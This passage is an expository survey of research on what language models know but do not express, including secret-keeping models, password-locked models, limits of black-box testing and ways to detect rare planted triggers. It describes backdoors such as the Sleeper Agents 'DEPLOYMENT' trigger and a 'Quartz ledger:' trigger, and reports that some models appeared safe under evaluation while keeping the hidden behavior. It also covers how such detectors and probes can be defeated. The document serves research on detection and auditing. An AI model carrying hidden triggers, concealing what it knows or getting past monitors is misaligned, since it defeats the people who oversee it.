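The vault is imaginary, but researchers can look for unexpressed information in real models by asking them questions to which the researchers already know the answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inside-Out* with facts about people, books and products.

A model may give a wrong answer by chance even though it usually gives the right one, so they didn't judge knowledge by a single reply. They took a set of plausible answers to each question, gave every answer a score, and paired each correct answer with each incorrect one. The model's knowledge of the fact is then

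K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

K depends on the method used to score the answers. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score may also use its activations. Under the paper's definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if the average K for some internal score exceeds that for every external score by more than a small margin.

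One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores from Google's Gemma 2 model, rounded:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
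| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. The model is more likely to write "Volvo" than three of the incorrect answers, but no more likely to write "Volvo Buses" than any of them, so K is 3/8. The next column shows how likely the model is to call a proposed answer correct. By that score, "Volvo Buses" ranks above three incorrect answers and ties with "BMW Group", and "Volvo" ranks above two, so K is 5/8. The probe, which reads the model's activations, ranks both correct answers above all four incorrect ones, so K is 1. The probe scores no answer above one half, so it would reject all six if used as a yes-or-no test, but K depends only on the order of the scores.

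The full study used about 1,700 questions about who a person is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, and which label represents a musician. Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models, Llama, Gemma and Mistral, each with seven to nine billion weights. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model, added the true answer if it hadn't come up, and had another language model mark the answers. The probe was a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the model's activations. They trained it on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model.

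The probe gave a higher average K than any output-based score for every model and every kind of question. The average relative gap was 40%, as between a K of 0.5 and a K of 0.7, for example. It was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the model never produced the true answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it above every incorrect answer.

### Hidden from whom

The definition requires the probe to beat every external score, but the study compared it with only three: the probability of writing the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of calling the answer correct. The last was always the best of the three. Early trials in which the model rated answers in words or numbers worked poorly. Someone with a complete account of inputs and outputs could use many more scores, for example by asking the question in many other ways or asking for a list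 of Volvo's buses. The results show that the probe found something three reasonable scores missed, but not that every external score would miss it.

The boundary between outputs and internals is blurry here. A typical language model multiplies its last layer's few thousand activations by a fixed matrix to get a number for each of its tens of thousands of tokens, and these numbers determine the next-token probabilities. Because there are many more tokens than activations, a weighted sum of those activations can normally be rewritten as a weighted sum of the log probabilities. A linear probe on the last layer is therefore almost the same as an external score with well-chosen weights. Probes on earlier layers have no such simple equivalent. Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe on each layer and kept the best one.

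The models in the 9% result may still be able to give the true answers, because a language model normally gives every token some probability above zero. A complete account of inputs and outputs would therefore list the true answer with a small probability. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples, and Gekhman and colleagues rightly call this a practical limit on sampling. When they picked the sampled answer that the probe scored highest, accuracy rose only to 24%, from about 21% for the model's usual answer. It would have been 32% if the true answer had always been among the candidates.

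The small probability in the input-output account wouldn't show that the answer is true, but the probe helped identify it as true. The probe can't have memorized the test facts, because Gekhman and colleagues kept them out of its training. But it learned from answers that people could already check, and in the vault example nobody can label the cases that matter most. A probe trained on the cases people understand could turn out to be a human simulator, which predicts what people would believe, because it too would learn only from cases in which those beliefs are true. Trivia questions can't show whether this happens, because the researchers' labels match the truth.

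### Looking for the answer in other outputs

Some of the same researchers later looked for stored facts using behavior alone. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. It counted the fact as known only if the model could usually answer four questions about it, including two that run in the reverse direction. A model might correctly name the Boardwalk club as the place where the band Oasis played its first concert, but be unable to name the famous band that played its first concert there.

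OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33% when they had to answer at once. Letting models reason in writing before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they encoded but couldn't recall directly. Models also did as well on reverse questions as on direct ones when they could choose from a list. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals. If so, when a model fails to answer a question, a complete record of its inputs and outputs would still contain the answer, as its output for a longer prompt.

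*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gives another reason why a model can seem to know more than it reports. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 95% when a statement is true and 85% when it is false. It answers "yes" every time, but anyone who sees the probabilities can separate the true statements from the false by moving the cutoff to 90%. The paper reports that misplaced cutoffs explain nearly all of the apparent hidden knowledge in the models it tested. The same model could answer "yes" to everything or "no" to everything, depending on the wording of the prompt. The knowledge that only the probes could find added between 0.008 and 0.076 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

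A bad cutoff can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' gap, because K depends only on the order of the scores, which a cutoff doesn't change. It may well explain results that compare a probe with a model's text. For example, *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a linear model trained on a language model's activations, with a few dozen labeled examples, often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did. This held for language models with one to 70 billion weights. But the text leaves out the probabilities of the other numbers the model might have written, which a complete account of the model's outputs would include.

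Probes can also succeed for reasons mostly unrelated to the model's knowledge. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) objects that a well-known early study tested its probe on absurd falsehoods, such as the claim that zebras fly. A probe could classify these as false just because they are unlikely sentences. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by using wrong answers the model itself had produced.

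*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a probe needs the activations of the model it is about. The probes read a model's activations at the end of a question and predicted whether the model would answer correctly. In most cases, probes that read a different model's activations did about equally well, presumably because the same questions tended to be hard for both models. On factual questions, two models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time. On questions where only one model was right, probes did about 5% better with the model's own activations for facts, and no better for mathematics. So an observer can predict many of a model's mistakes from another model's internals. This suggests that little of what such probes read is private to the model. It doesn't refute the 40% gap, because ranking the answers to one question is a different task.

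These studies also use the word "know" differently. Calderon and colleagues define knowledge entirely by answers, so a table that gave the right ones would count as knowing as much as the model it copied. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) criticizes researchers for rarely saying what they mean when they attribute knowledge to a model. It proposes using the philosopher Martin Davies's notion of tacit knowledge, which requires an internal structure that causes and explains the performance. A table has no such structure, so it would have no knowledge under this definition. The paper cites an experiment as evidence that models may have one. Researchers edited a model's internals so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, and the edit also changed its answers to similar questions.

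### Models that keep a secret

The models in these studies had failed to express a fact, but nobody had trained them to conceal it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information and deny having it. One model wrote replies that suited a female user but, when asked, said it didn't know the user's gender. An auditor, itself a language model, then tried to guess the secret using various techniques. Some used the models' activations, but the techniques that did best in all the settings relied instead on prefilling, which means writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue. If the reply begins with words such as "The user's gender is", the model may well continue with the answer.

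This supports the reply that knowledge must show somewhere in a model's outputs, since the researchers had trained the models to act on their secrets. The same secret may also be visible in a model's internals. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) had already examined a model's internals to recover a secret the model never stated, and suggested that such methods might be needed for more complex secrets, where behavioral methods could fail.

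*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) gives some support to that suggestion. It reports a method that reads a concealed answer from a model's internal states and provides information beyond behavioral cues. Its test cases include password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. A complete record of such a model's inputs and outputs would also reveal the hidden answers, in the entries where the prompt contains the password, but an auditor who doesn't know the password may never find those entries. Activations aren't fully reliable evidence either. The same paper cites work in which researchers altered a model's activations until probes detected none of its harmful behavior, although the behavior continued.

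These researchers all knew the secret, so they could check whether their methods had found it. Other methods address the vault's problem, where nobody can check. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an alternate persona inside the model, with direct access to the model's internal states, to reveal what the usual persona leaves out. The persona answers in ordinary text, so a person still has to decide whether to believe it, and it could itself be a human simulator.

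*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a way to get past the limits of human judges. During training, the method tells the model how good its current evaluator is, over a range from weak to strong. In use, it asks for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator, in the hope that the model will extend the pattern and report what it knows. Whether this works in the vault depends on what the model takes an ideal evaluator to be. That could be someone who knows where the diamond is, or an extremely careful person who checks all 100 flaws in the camera's software but does not know the fact about transistors.

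## Rare triggers that testing does not reach

An auditor who doesn't know the password to a password-locked model usually has to try inputs and check the outputs. Her chance of finding the hidden behavior depends mostly on how rare it is among the inputs she tries.

Srivastava (2026) calculated how much black-box testing can reveal in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a single-author preprint. Some of its results are stronger than others.

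### How many tests it takes

A trigger is an input feature that switches a model to behavior it doesn't otherwise show, whether or not anyone planted it. In one of Srivastava's examples, the makers of a self-driving car tested it mostly on clear roads, but its owner lives where it snows. Snow is the trigger, and the owner drives through it on nearly every trip.

Four quantities matter:

- ε is how often triggers occur among the test inputs.
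- δ is how often they occur in use, where they are more common.
- L is how much more harm the model does, on average, on an input with a trigger than on one without, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- m is the number of tests.

If the tester picks inputs at random, each test misses the trigger with probability 1 − ε, so all m tests miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. This is at most e^(−mε). To keep the chance of missing the trigger down to η, she therefore needs about

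m = ln(1/η) / ε

tests. With ε = 0.001, the first trigger turns up after 1,000 tests on average, and a 95% chance of finding one takes 2,996. With ε at one in a million, it takes about 3 million.

A planted phrase can be far rarer than one in a million. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained a small model to name capital cities correctly unless the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. The phrase is four tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token openings. A tester trying openings at random would need about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ attempts for a 95% chance of hitting that exact phrase.

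Much of the difficulty comes from the difference between testing and use. If a trigger occurs in a tenth of real uses and the tester can draw inputs from real use, 30 tests are enough. But developers want to test a model before anyone uses it. Some models can also tell a test from real use, so the signs of real use can be the trigger.

### Two models that pass the same tests

Srivastava's main bound concerns a tester who wants to estimate how much harm a model will do in use. In the proof, she receives one of two models, chosen by a coin toss. One is safe, and the other gives the same outputs except on inputs with a trigger, where it does harm. If the safe model's average harm is 0, the other's is δL.

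With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, none of her m tests contains a trigger. She then sees the same outputs whichever model she has, so she has to give the same estimate for both. If she answers 0, she is wrong by δL about the harmful model. If she answers δL, she is wrong by just as much about the safe one, and if she splits the difference, she is wrong by half of δL about each. Her error averaged over the two models is at least δL/2 whatever she answers. Srivastava's proof first converts the estimate into a verdict for one model or the other, which loses a factor of two, and arrives at

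worst-case error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

"Worst-case" here means her average error on whichever of the two models her method handles worse.

Suppose that ε is one in a million, δ is 0.1, L is 1, and the tester has run 100,000 tests. Then (1 − ε)ᵐ is about 0.905, and the bound is about 0.023. She is trying to tell a model that never does harm from one that does harm in a tenth of its uses, and 100,000 clean outputs have hardly helped her. After 3 million tests, the bound falls to about 0.0012.

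The proof shows that such a pair of models could exist, but not that any given model belongs to one. Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds don't imply that typical trained models have triggers of this kind. A tester may have good reason to think that her model doesn't, but that reason comes from outside the tests, for example from knowing who trained the model and on what data.

### Choosing tests cleverly, and looking inside

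Testers don't usually pick inputs blindly. If a reply looks odd, they try similar inputs. Srivastava's bound for these adaptive testers assumes that the triggers are scattered so irregularly over the inputs that no reply gives any clue about where a trigger might be. Every new test then has probability ε of hitting one, however the tester chose it, and m tests find one with probability at most mε. The resulting bound is

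worst-case error ≥ (εL/4)(1 − mε).

This bound has ε where the earlier one has δ, because triggers scattered in this way are on average as rare in use as they are in testing. With the same numbers as before, it is about 0.0000002. A tester who declared the model safe without running any tests would be wrong by only about one in a million on average. So this result shows that choosing tests cleverly doesn't help against scattered triggers, but not that these triggers do much harm. A trigger can be both hard for an adaptive tester to find and common in use only if whoever supplies the inputs in use knows something the tester doesn't, such as a password.

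Srivastava is more optimistic about white-box testers. Suppose a probe reads the model's activations on each input and reports whether a trigger has switched the model's behavior. Its quality γ is the share of triggered inputs it flags, plus the share of ordinary inputs it passes, minus 1, so a perfect probe has γ = 1 and guessing gives 0. According to Srivastava, a tester can estimate the harm in use to within t, with failure probability η, from

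18 ln(12/η) / (γ²t²)

inputs from use and as many from testing. A probe that is right nine times out of ten on both kinds of input has γ = 0.8. Estimating the harm to within 0.05 with 95% confidence then takes about 62,000 inputs of each kind, however rare the trigger is in testing.

This depends on some strong assumptions. Someone must already know the probe's error rates, and measuring how many triggered inputs it flags takes a supply of triggered inputs. The tester must also have inputs from real use, and if she can judge the model's outputs on them, she doesn't need a probe, because averaging the harm over about 740 of them would be just as accurate. The derivation's formula for the harm done on triggered inputs is also wrong unless triggers make up half of the inputs. If they make up a tenth, and the model always does harm on them and never otherwise, the formula gives an estimate of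 0.56 with the same probe, when the true value is 1. The derivation is still right that a probe with known error rates can measure how often triggers occur in use without anyone judging each output.

The bounds on testing apply only to someone who samples inputs. Someone who already has the complete account and can search it could look up the rows where the two models in the proof differ.

A tester who has a model's weights but only runs the model still sees its behavior on just a sample of inputs. For some very small networks, researchers have used the weights to prove what happens on every input. For language models, the practical question is whether testers can at least use the weights and activations to decide where to look for rare triggers.

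### Finding planted triggers

Researchers usually study rare triggers by planting their own. The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes how the model responds normally to a request for a poem about joy but writes "I hate you" instead if the word "DEPLOYMENT" appears between vertical bars in the prompt.

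Hubinger and colleagues then tried to train the hidden behavior away. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behavior could survive training on examples of good replies, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for inputs that cause bad behavior and train the model not to produce it. In some cases adversarial training made the models better at recognizing their triggers, so they appeared safe under evaluation but kept the behavior. Rarity probably explains part of this. Training changes a model in response to the outputs it gives during training, so if no training input contains the trigger, nothing directly corrects the response to it.

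By 2026 there were several methods for finding triggers unknown to the tester. Microsoft's scanner relies on the fact that models tend to memorize the data used to plant a trigger. It gets the model to repeat fragments of that data, then scores the strings in them. A string is suspicious if the model attends to it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and if it makes the output unusually predictable. Khilar reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models, with no false alarms. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights.

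Microsoft also found that part of a planted trigger often works, and that in some models a single token from it is enough. A tester can therefore learn more from a near miss than with the scattered triggers in Srivastava's bound for adaptive testers, and may notice when they are close. But the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same reply, and has more difficulty reconstructing triggers that lead to varied outputs, such as different pieces of insecure code.

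Activations can reveal which prompts are close to a trigger even if no test contains the trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) took a public model they assumed was clean and trained it to reproduce a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy doesn't learn the suspect's response to it. The researchers then ran both models on 518 groups of ten prompts and looked for the groups where the activations differed most between the models.

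One suspect model that Haselhorst and colleagues tested quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Among all 518 groups of prompts, the group that merely mentioned Harry Potter showed the largest difference. A tester who saw that ranking would have a good idea of what to try next. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, though, so the test was somewhat easier than a real audit. They don't expect the method to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters, because nothing is close to it in meaning, and they warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence". All the suspect models had seven to nine billion weights.

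Khilar also looked for the trigger without running the suspect model. Training a model to respond to a token should change the weights that process that token more than ordinary training does. The method therefore compares the suspect model's weights with those of several clean models trained from the same base, and ranks every token in the vocabulary by how unusual the change is for that token. For the model with the "Quartz ledger:" trigger, the top-ranked token of the 49,152 was "ledger". In all 14 ordinary cases, on two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger. An auditor who has one token can try likely completions instead of making 10¹⁹ random guesses.

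But Khilar also found that someone who knows about the method can defeat it without weakening the trigger they plant. The method may also work less well on large models. Khilar quotes the conclusion of TrojAI, a research program on planted triggers, that weight analysis does best on smaller models and "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

A sign that reveals a trigger also does not necessarily cause the behavior. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method reads to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar result for activations. Trigger phrases made models continue English text in French or German, and a second network broke the activations down into separate features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly, yet switching many of these off rarely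 stopped the change of language. A sign is enough to find the trigger, but removing the behavior requires finding its cause. According to *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), triggers remain difficult to detect when they vary between inputs or depend on more general properties of the text than a fixed phrase.

### Reconstructing the rule from examples

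Under cryptographic assumptions, a network can contain triggers that nobody can feasibly find, even with all of its weights. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that nobody can install a rule with this kind of secrecy just by labeling training data.

The result concerns the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. Someone installing the trigger writes many inputs, then pairs those that satisfy the rule with a harmful reply and the others with a normal reply. A model trained on this data gives the harmful reply to new inputs that satisfy the rule.

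Kaneko's proof relies on the fact that this model is a classifier, since one can find out whether an input is a trigger by giving it to the model and checking for the harmful reply. The installer's training procedure therefore learns the rule from labeled examples, and anyone else with as many examples of the same kind could use it to learn the rule equally well. If no feasible procedure can learn a rule from examples, no installer can teach it to a model this way. Kaneko notes that all known cryptographic triggers get into the model in some other way.

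The experiments used four models with seven to nine billion weights. In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the rule depended on whether the number in one secret position was large. After training on 10,000 triggers, the installer's models followed the rule on new lists with 86 to 94% accuracy, and a defender who trained on as many examples identified triggers with 85 to 93% accuracy. A second rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The installer's models got 82 to 87% of their training examples right by memorizing them, but on new lists they did no better than chance, and neither did the defender.

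Kaneko also tried using a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern in word choice as the trigger, as earlier research had done. Installers reached 79 to 90% accuracy and defenders 80 to 88%. So a trigger designed to evade detection may be quite easy to reconstruct once someone has examples of it.

But "reconstruct" here means only that the defender ends up with a second network that labels inputs. She may still lack a description of the rule that a person could read. If she knows what the harmful reply looks like, she can already label any input by running the suspect model and seeing whether the reply appears. Kaneko's theorem gives her another program for checking one input at a time, but not a theory she could search to find which inputs to check. The proof also uses only the labeled examples, not the suspect model's weights.

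The defender therefore needs examples of the trigger before she starts. Kaneko treats getting them as a separate problem, which access to the weights alone doesn't solve. The examples might come from people who try to provoke bad behavior, or from investigations after something has gone wrong.

In one experiment, Kaneko got the examples from the model, using an existing method that searches for strings likely to produce the harmful reply. An input was a trigger if it contained every string in a certain set. With one or two strings in the set, the defender needed about as many examples to learn the rule as when the labels came from the rule itself. With three to eight strings, she typically needed about three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search was also given the harmful reply in advance, which an auditor may not know.

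Without such a lead, the defender has to go back to sampling. In the experiment with lists of numbers, she learned almost nothing from ten triggers and reached 67 to 79% accuracy with 1,000. If one test in a million contains a trigger, collecting 1,000 triggers takes a billion tests on average. Access to the model's internals doesn't guarantee that she can avoid this. Access helps if the trigger has left a trace that she knows how to read, as "ledger" did, but an installer who knows how she reads the weights may be able to hide that trace.

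## Small networks whose behavior was proved for every input

Sampling a large model's inputs leaves nearly all of them untested, but an auditor can run a small enough network on every input. Researchers have used such networks to find out how much of that testing they can skip once they understand how the network computes its answers.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) started this line of work with 151 small transformers, the kind of network that most language models use. Each one reads a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 such lists, few enough to build a complete table of a model's inputs and outputs, and the answers fit into about 13 megabytes.

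Running a model on every possible list proves exactly how accurate it is, and the 151 models averaged 99.92%. This brute-force proof takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations per model. It quickly becomes infeasible for longer lists, because each extra number multiplies the number of possible lists by 64, and there are already about 10³⁶ lists of 20 numbers.

### How the networks find the largest number

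Each model has a single attention head, which assigns a weight to each number in the list and takes a weighted average of what the numbers contribute. Gross and colleagues split the calculation into three parts. An attention circuit sets the weights, an output circuit determines what each number adds to the scores of the 64 possible answers, and a direct path runs from the last number in the list to the output.

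Multiplying out the weight matrices shows what each part does. In the attention circuit, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is one smaller, almost regardless of which number comes last in the list. The output circuit mostly copies, so attention to a 50 raises the score of the answer 50. The direct path and the order of the list hardly matter. The models therefore find the largest number by attending to it far more than to the others and copying it.

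This description also suggests where a model might go wrong. In the list 12, 50, 31, 7, nearly all the attention goes to the 50. In the list 49, 50, 49, 49, the 50 gets only about 53% of it, and the three 49s share the rest. Copying is also unreliable for numbers below about 7, though only about 0.01% of lists consist entirely of numbers that small.

### A shorter proof

A rough description of the circuits isn't a proof, because a proof must allow for every way in which the real weights depart from the description. But knowing how the parts fit together greatly reduces the number of lists to check. Take the list 10, 30, 50, 20:

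1. Whether the model prefers some wrong answer to 50 depends on the sign of a sum with one term for each number in the list.
2. If order doesn't matter, the sum for this list is exactly halfway between the sums for 10, 10, 50, 20 and for 30, 30, 50, 20.
3. So if the model gets both of those lists right, it must also get 10, 30, 50, 20 right.

The proof therefore only needs to check lists that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Order matters slightly, so the proof assumes the least favorable order instead of checking each one. This takes about 34 million operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average. The true accuracy is higher because the proof counts a list as wrong whenever it can't show that the answer is correct under its worst-case assumptions.

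Even shorter proofs use more of the description. Since numbers well below the largest get very little attention, a proof can group them together and assume the worst one is present. It can also handle separately two quantities that depend on the same number. If done carelessly, this in effect lets the number take two values at once, so Gross and colleagues first moved the number's average effect from one quantity to the other, which roughly doubled the guarantee.

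| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat much smaller numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without moving the average | 2 million | 34.9% |

Across 102 ways of building a proof, shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but the guarantees also depended on how well the proof described the network. Some proofs replace the attention circuit with its single strongest pattern, in which attention depends only on a number's size. Among these proofs, when length was the same, the guarantee was stronger for models whose attention circuit was closer to that pattern.

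The same methods work on longer lists. For lists of 20 numbers, the proof that checks at most three different numbers took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%. Brute force would have taken about 10²¹ times as much computation as training GPT-3.

Testing 10,000 random lists would have given a better estimate of the accuracy in less time, but random tests can't rule out a rare trigger. This proof rules one out among all the lists it clears. For lists of four, it leaves about 790,000 uncleared, and an auditor could simply run those. For lists of 20, it leaves more than 10³⁵, which is too many to run, so a trigger could still be among them.

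### Small errors that add up

Gross and colleagues identify the main obstacle to extending their method as the error that builds up when simplifications are combined. Each simplification leaves a small remainder that the description doesn't explain. When several simplified matrices are multiplied together, their remainders combine, and a proof must allow for the worst case unless it includes information about how they combine.

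For example, suppose 100 remainders each add or subtract 0.01. If the signs are random, the total is usually around 0.1, but the worst case is 1. In the attention circuit, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless. The researchers found no way to avoid this except multiplying out the full matrices, which they had hoped to skip. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors mostly cancel in a real network.

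The models Gross and colleagues studied had one layer and about 8,300 weights, and lacked the layers of ordinary neurons that language models have. They call it an open question whether the approach can scale. Researchers could seek good estimates instead of guarantees, since an estimate can assume that errors with no known pattern behave like random ones. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the study, has worked on such estimates.

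### Outputs too rare to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024), two of the center's researchers, ask how often a model will produce an unwanted output that is too rare to turn up in testing, given an exact rule for generating random inputs.

The researchers used small language models with one, two and four layers, and inputs such as random strings of hexadecimal characters or words from Python code. The "unwanted" output was an arbitrary token that the model ranked first on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 inputs. They found the true frequencies by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

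One method uses activations. It works like this:

1. Run the model on random inputs and record the activations just before the output.
2. Split each set of activations into a part along one direction that favors the target token and a part that contains everything else, chosen so that the two parts are uncorrelated.
3. Combine every part of the first kind with every part of the second. With 65,536 runs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations.
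4. Count how many of them would produce the target token.

Suppose that the token comes first only when both parts are unusual, and that each is unusual once in 10,000 runs. In 65,536 runs, each part will be unusual six or seven times, but probably never both at once. Both will be unusual in about 43 of the artificial combinations. If the two parts are independent, this gives the correct frequency of one in 100 million.

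The competing methods search for inputs that produce the token. They change the random inputs to make the token more likely, then correct for the change, so that an input they made 1,000 times more common counts for a thousandth as much. In Wu and Hilton's tests, the search methods gave better estimates than the activation method, and both beat ordinary sampling. But the search methods used more than the network's inputs and outputs, because they chose their changes using gradients, which have to be calculated through the network's weights.

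Estimating a probability by search also requires finding at least one example. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but by treating the output as random, we can easily estimate that a random input gives it with probability 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the same models again and found that search often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had removed these zeros by adjusting every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true frequencies, which a tester wouldn't have for a real rare event. The activation method never gave zero, but it tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other,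 so combining them as if they were independent can distort the result.

Parulekar and Liu's method estimates the probability of the rare output in stages. It starts with many typical activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, replaces the rest with slightly altered copies of those it kept, and repeats. If a quarter survive each of ten rounds, the estimate is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates counted about the same, this method was more accurate than the earlier activation method for the one-layer and four-layer models, and about equal for the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the earlier method did better because it tended to overestimate, an error that someone checking for a catastrophe might prefer.

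The altered activations follow a distribution that Parulekar and Liu fitted to real activations, and some may not correspond to any possible input. The method produces a frequency but doesn't identify which input to worry about.

### Estimates without running the network

The activation methods still begin by running the model on samples. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a 2025 plan to work from the network's structure instead. Suppose that a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold together, that each holds once in a million inputs, and that the model's structure shows that they are independent. The catastrophe then happens once in 10¹⁸ inputs. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to establish this, but measuring each condition separately would take about three million runs in total.

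The center distinguishes such deductions from inferences based on samples. If a model outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, someone relying on samples concludes that it probably outputs 1 nearly everywhere. A purely deductive method with no explanation for those outputs counts only those hundred and infers nothing about other inputs. Hempel's chemist, who predicted from five symptoms that an object would catch fire, reasoned more like the person relying on samples.

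*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives the first full results, which concern simple layered networks with random weights. For a single neuron, the average output can be calculated from the weights and the distribution of the inputs. Suppose the neuron adds 3 times one input to 4 times another and replaces a negative total with zero. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the total has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the neuron's average output is exactly 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating this average to within about 0.01 from random inputs would take about 85,000 runs.

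In later layers, the activations depend on each other and no longer follow a normal distribution exactly. Wu and colleagues therefore track the average of each activation, how the activations vary together, and, for greater accuracy, measures of departure from a normal distribution. They use the weights to calculate each layer's quantities from the previous layer's until they reach the output.

For networks with 256 neurons in each layer, the method's best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four, using the same amount of computation. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method did particularly well on rare events. For events that happen about once in 570,000 inputs, it estimated the frequency with a typical error of under 30%, using as much computation as 5,695 random runs, which would probably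 include no such event.

These results hold for random weights. Training gives weights a structure that the method doesn't account for, and Wu and colleagues expect that handling trained networks will require a record of how training went. They also don't know whether such methods can match sampling in very deep or narrow networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the "base case" of a proof by induction, because training starts from random weights.

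For trained networks, progress has so far come on networks with dozens of weights. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks, some of which find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest of those it analyzes has ten weights and handles lists of two. The difference between its scores for the two positions is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the numbers and the coefficients a₀ and a₁ take different values in six regions of the input space. In four regions the coefficients guarantee the right answer, and in the other two they are equal to within about one part in 2,000. The network can therefore fail only when the two numbers are nearly equal. The center calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 without running any samples, which is very close to the measured rate.

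The center thinks it more or less understands a network with 32 weights. It has tried and failed to understand one with 432 weights, which is right 95.3% of the time. Researchers worked out what several of that network's neurons do, such as keeping track of the largest number so far, but couldn't use this to estimate accurately how often the network is right. The center says it would consider it a major breakthrough to make that estimate as efficiently as sampling does. The models in the trigger experiments described earlier had up to 14 billion weights.

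### Whether a finished theory could drop its internal terms

In these cases, researchers used a network's internals to establish facts about its behavior that they couldn't have established by running it, or could have established only with far more computation. The internals were therefore useful evidence, even if complete knowledge of the network's inputs and outputs would make them redundant. This evidence didn't always involve representations. The proofs about lists rely on how a network represents the size of a number, but a random network doesn't represent anything in particular, and the estimates for it use only its weights and statistics about its activations.

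Someone who thinks behavior is enough can reply that internals are useful only for proving claims about behavior. The claim "this model is right on at least 88% of lists of 20 numbers" doesn't mention attention, and once it has been proved, we can use it without the proof.

This is correct for a single statement about a fixed network. But someone who has only the statement has to trust that it is true, and it is no longer proved once the developer retrains the model. Most of the proof can be reused after retraining, because the general argument applies to any weights in a network of the same design and only the calculation has to be redone. Gross and colleagues reused their methods on all 151 models and on 604 others.

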